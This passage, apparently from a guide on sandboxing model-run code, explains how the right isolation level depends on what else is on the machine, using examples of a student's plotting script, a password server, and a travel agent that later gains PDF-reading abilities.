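The table is based on judgment rather than measurement, and the right choice of isolation can change with the value of what else is on the machine. A plain process with a time limit is reasonable for a student who asks a model to plot rainfall data on a spare laptop. The same program on a server that holds customers' passwords needs at least a container, even if its author is careless rather than malicious.

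The travel agent falls in the second row as long as it only compares prices and books tickets. If its developer later lets it install packages to read strangers' PDF files, the agent moves to the fourth row. The developer should change the sandbox before adding the feature, because a malicious PDF could arrive the day the feature is released.
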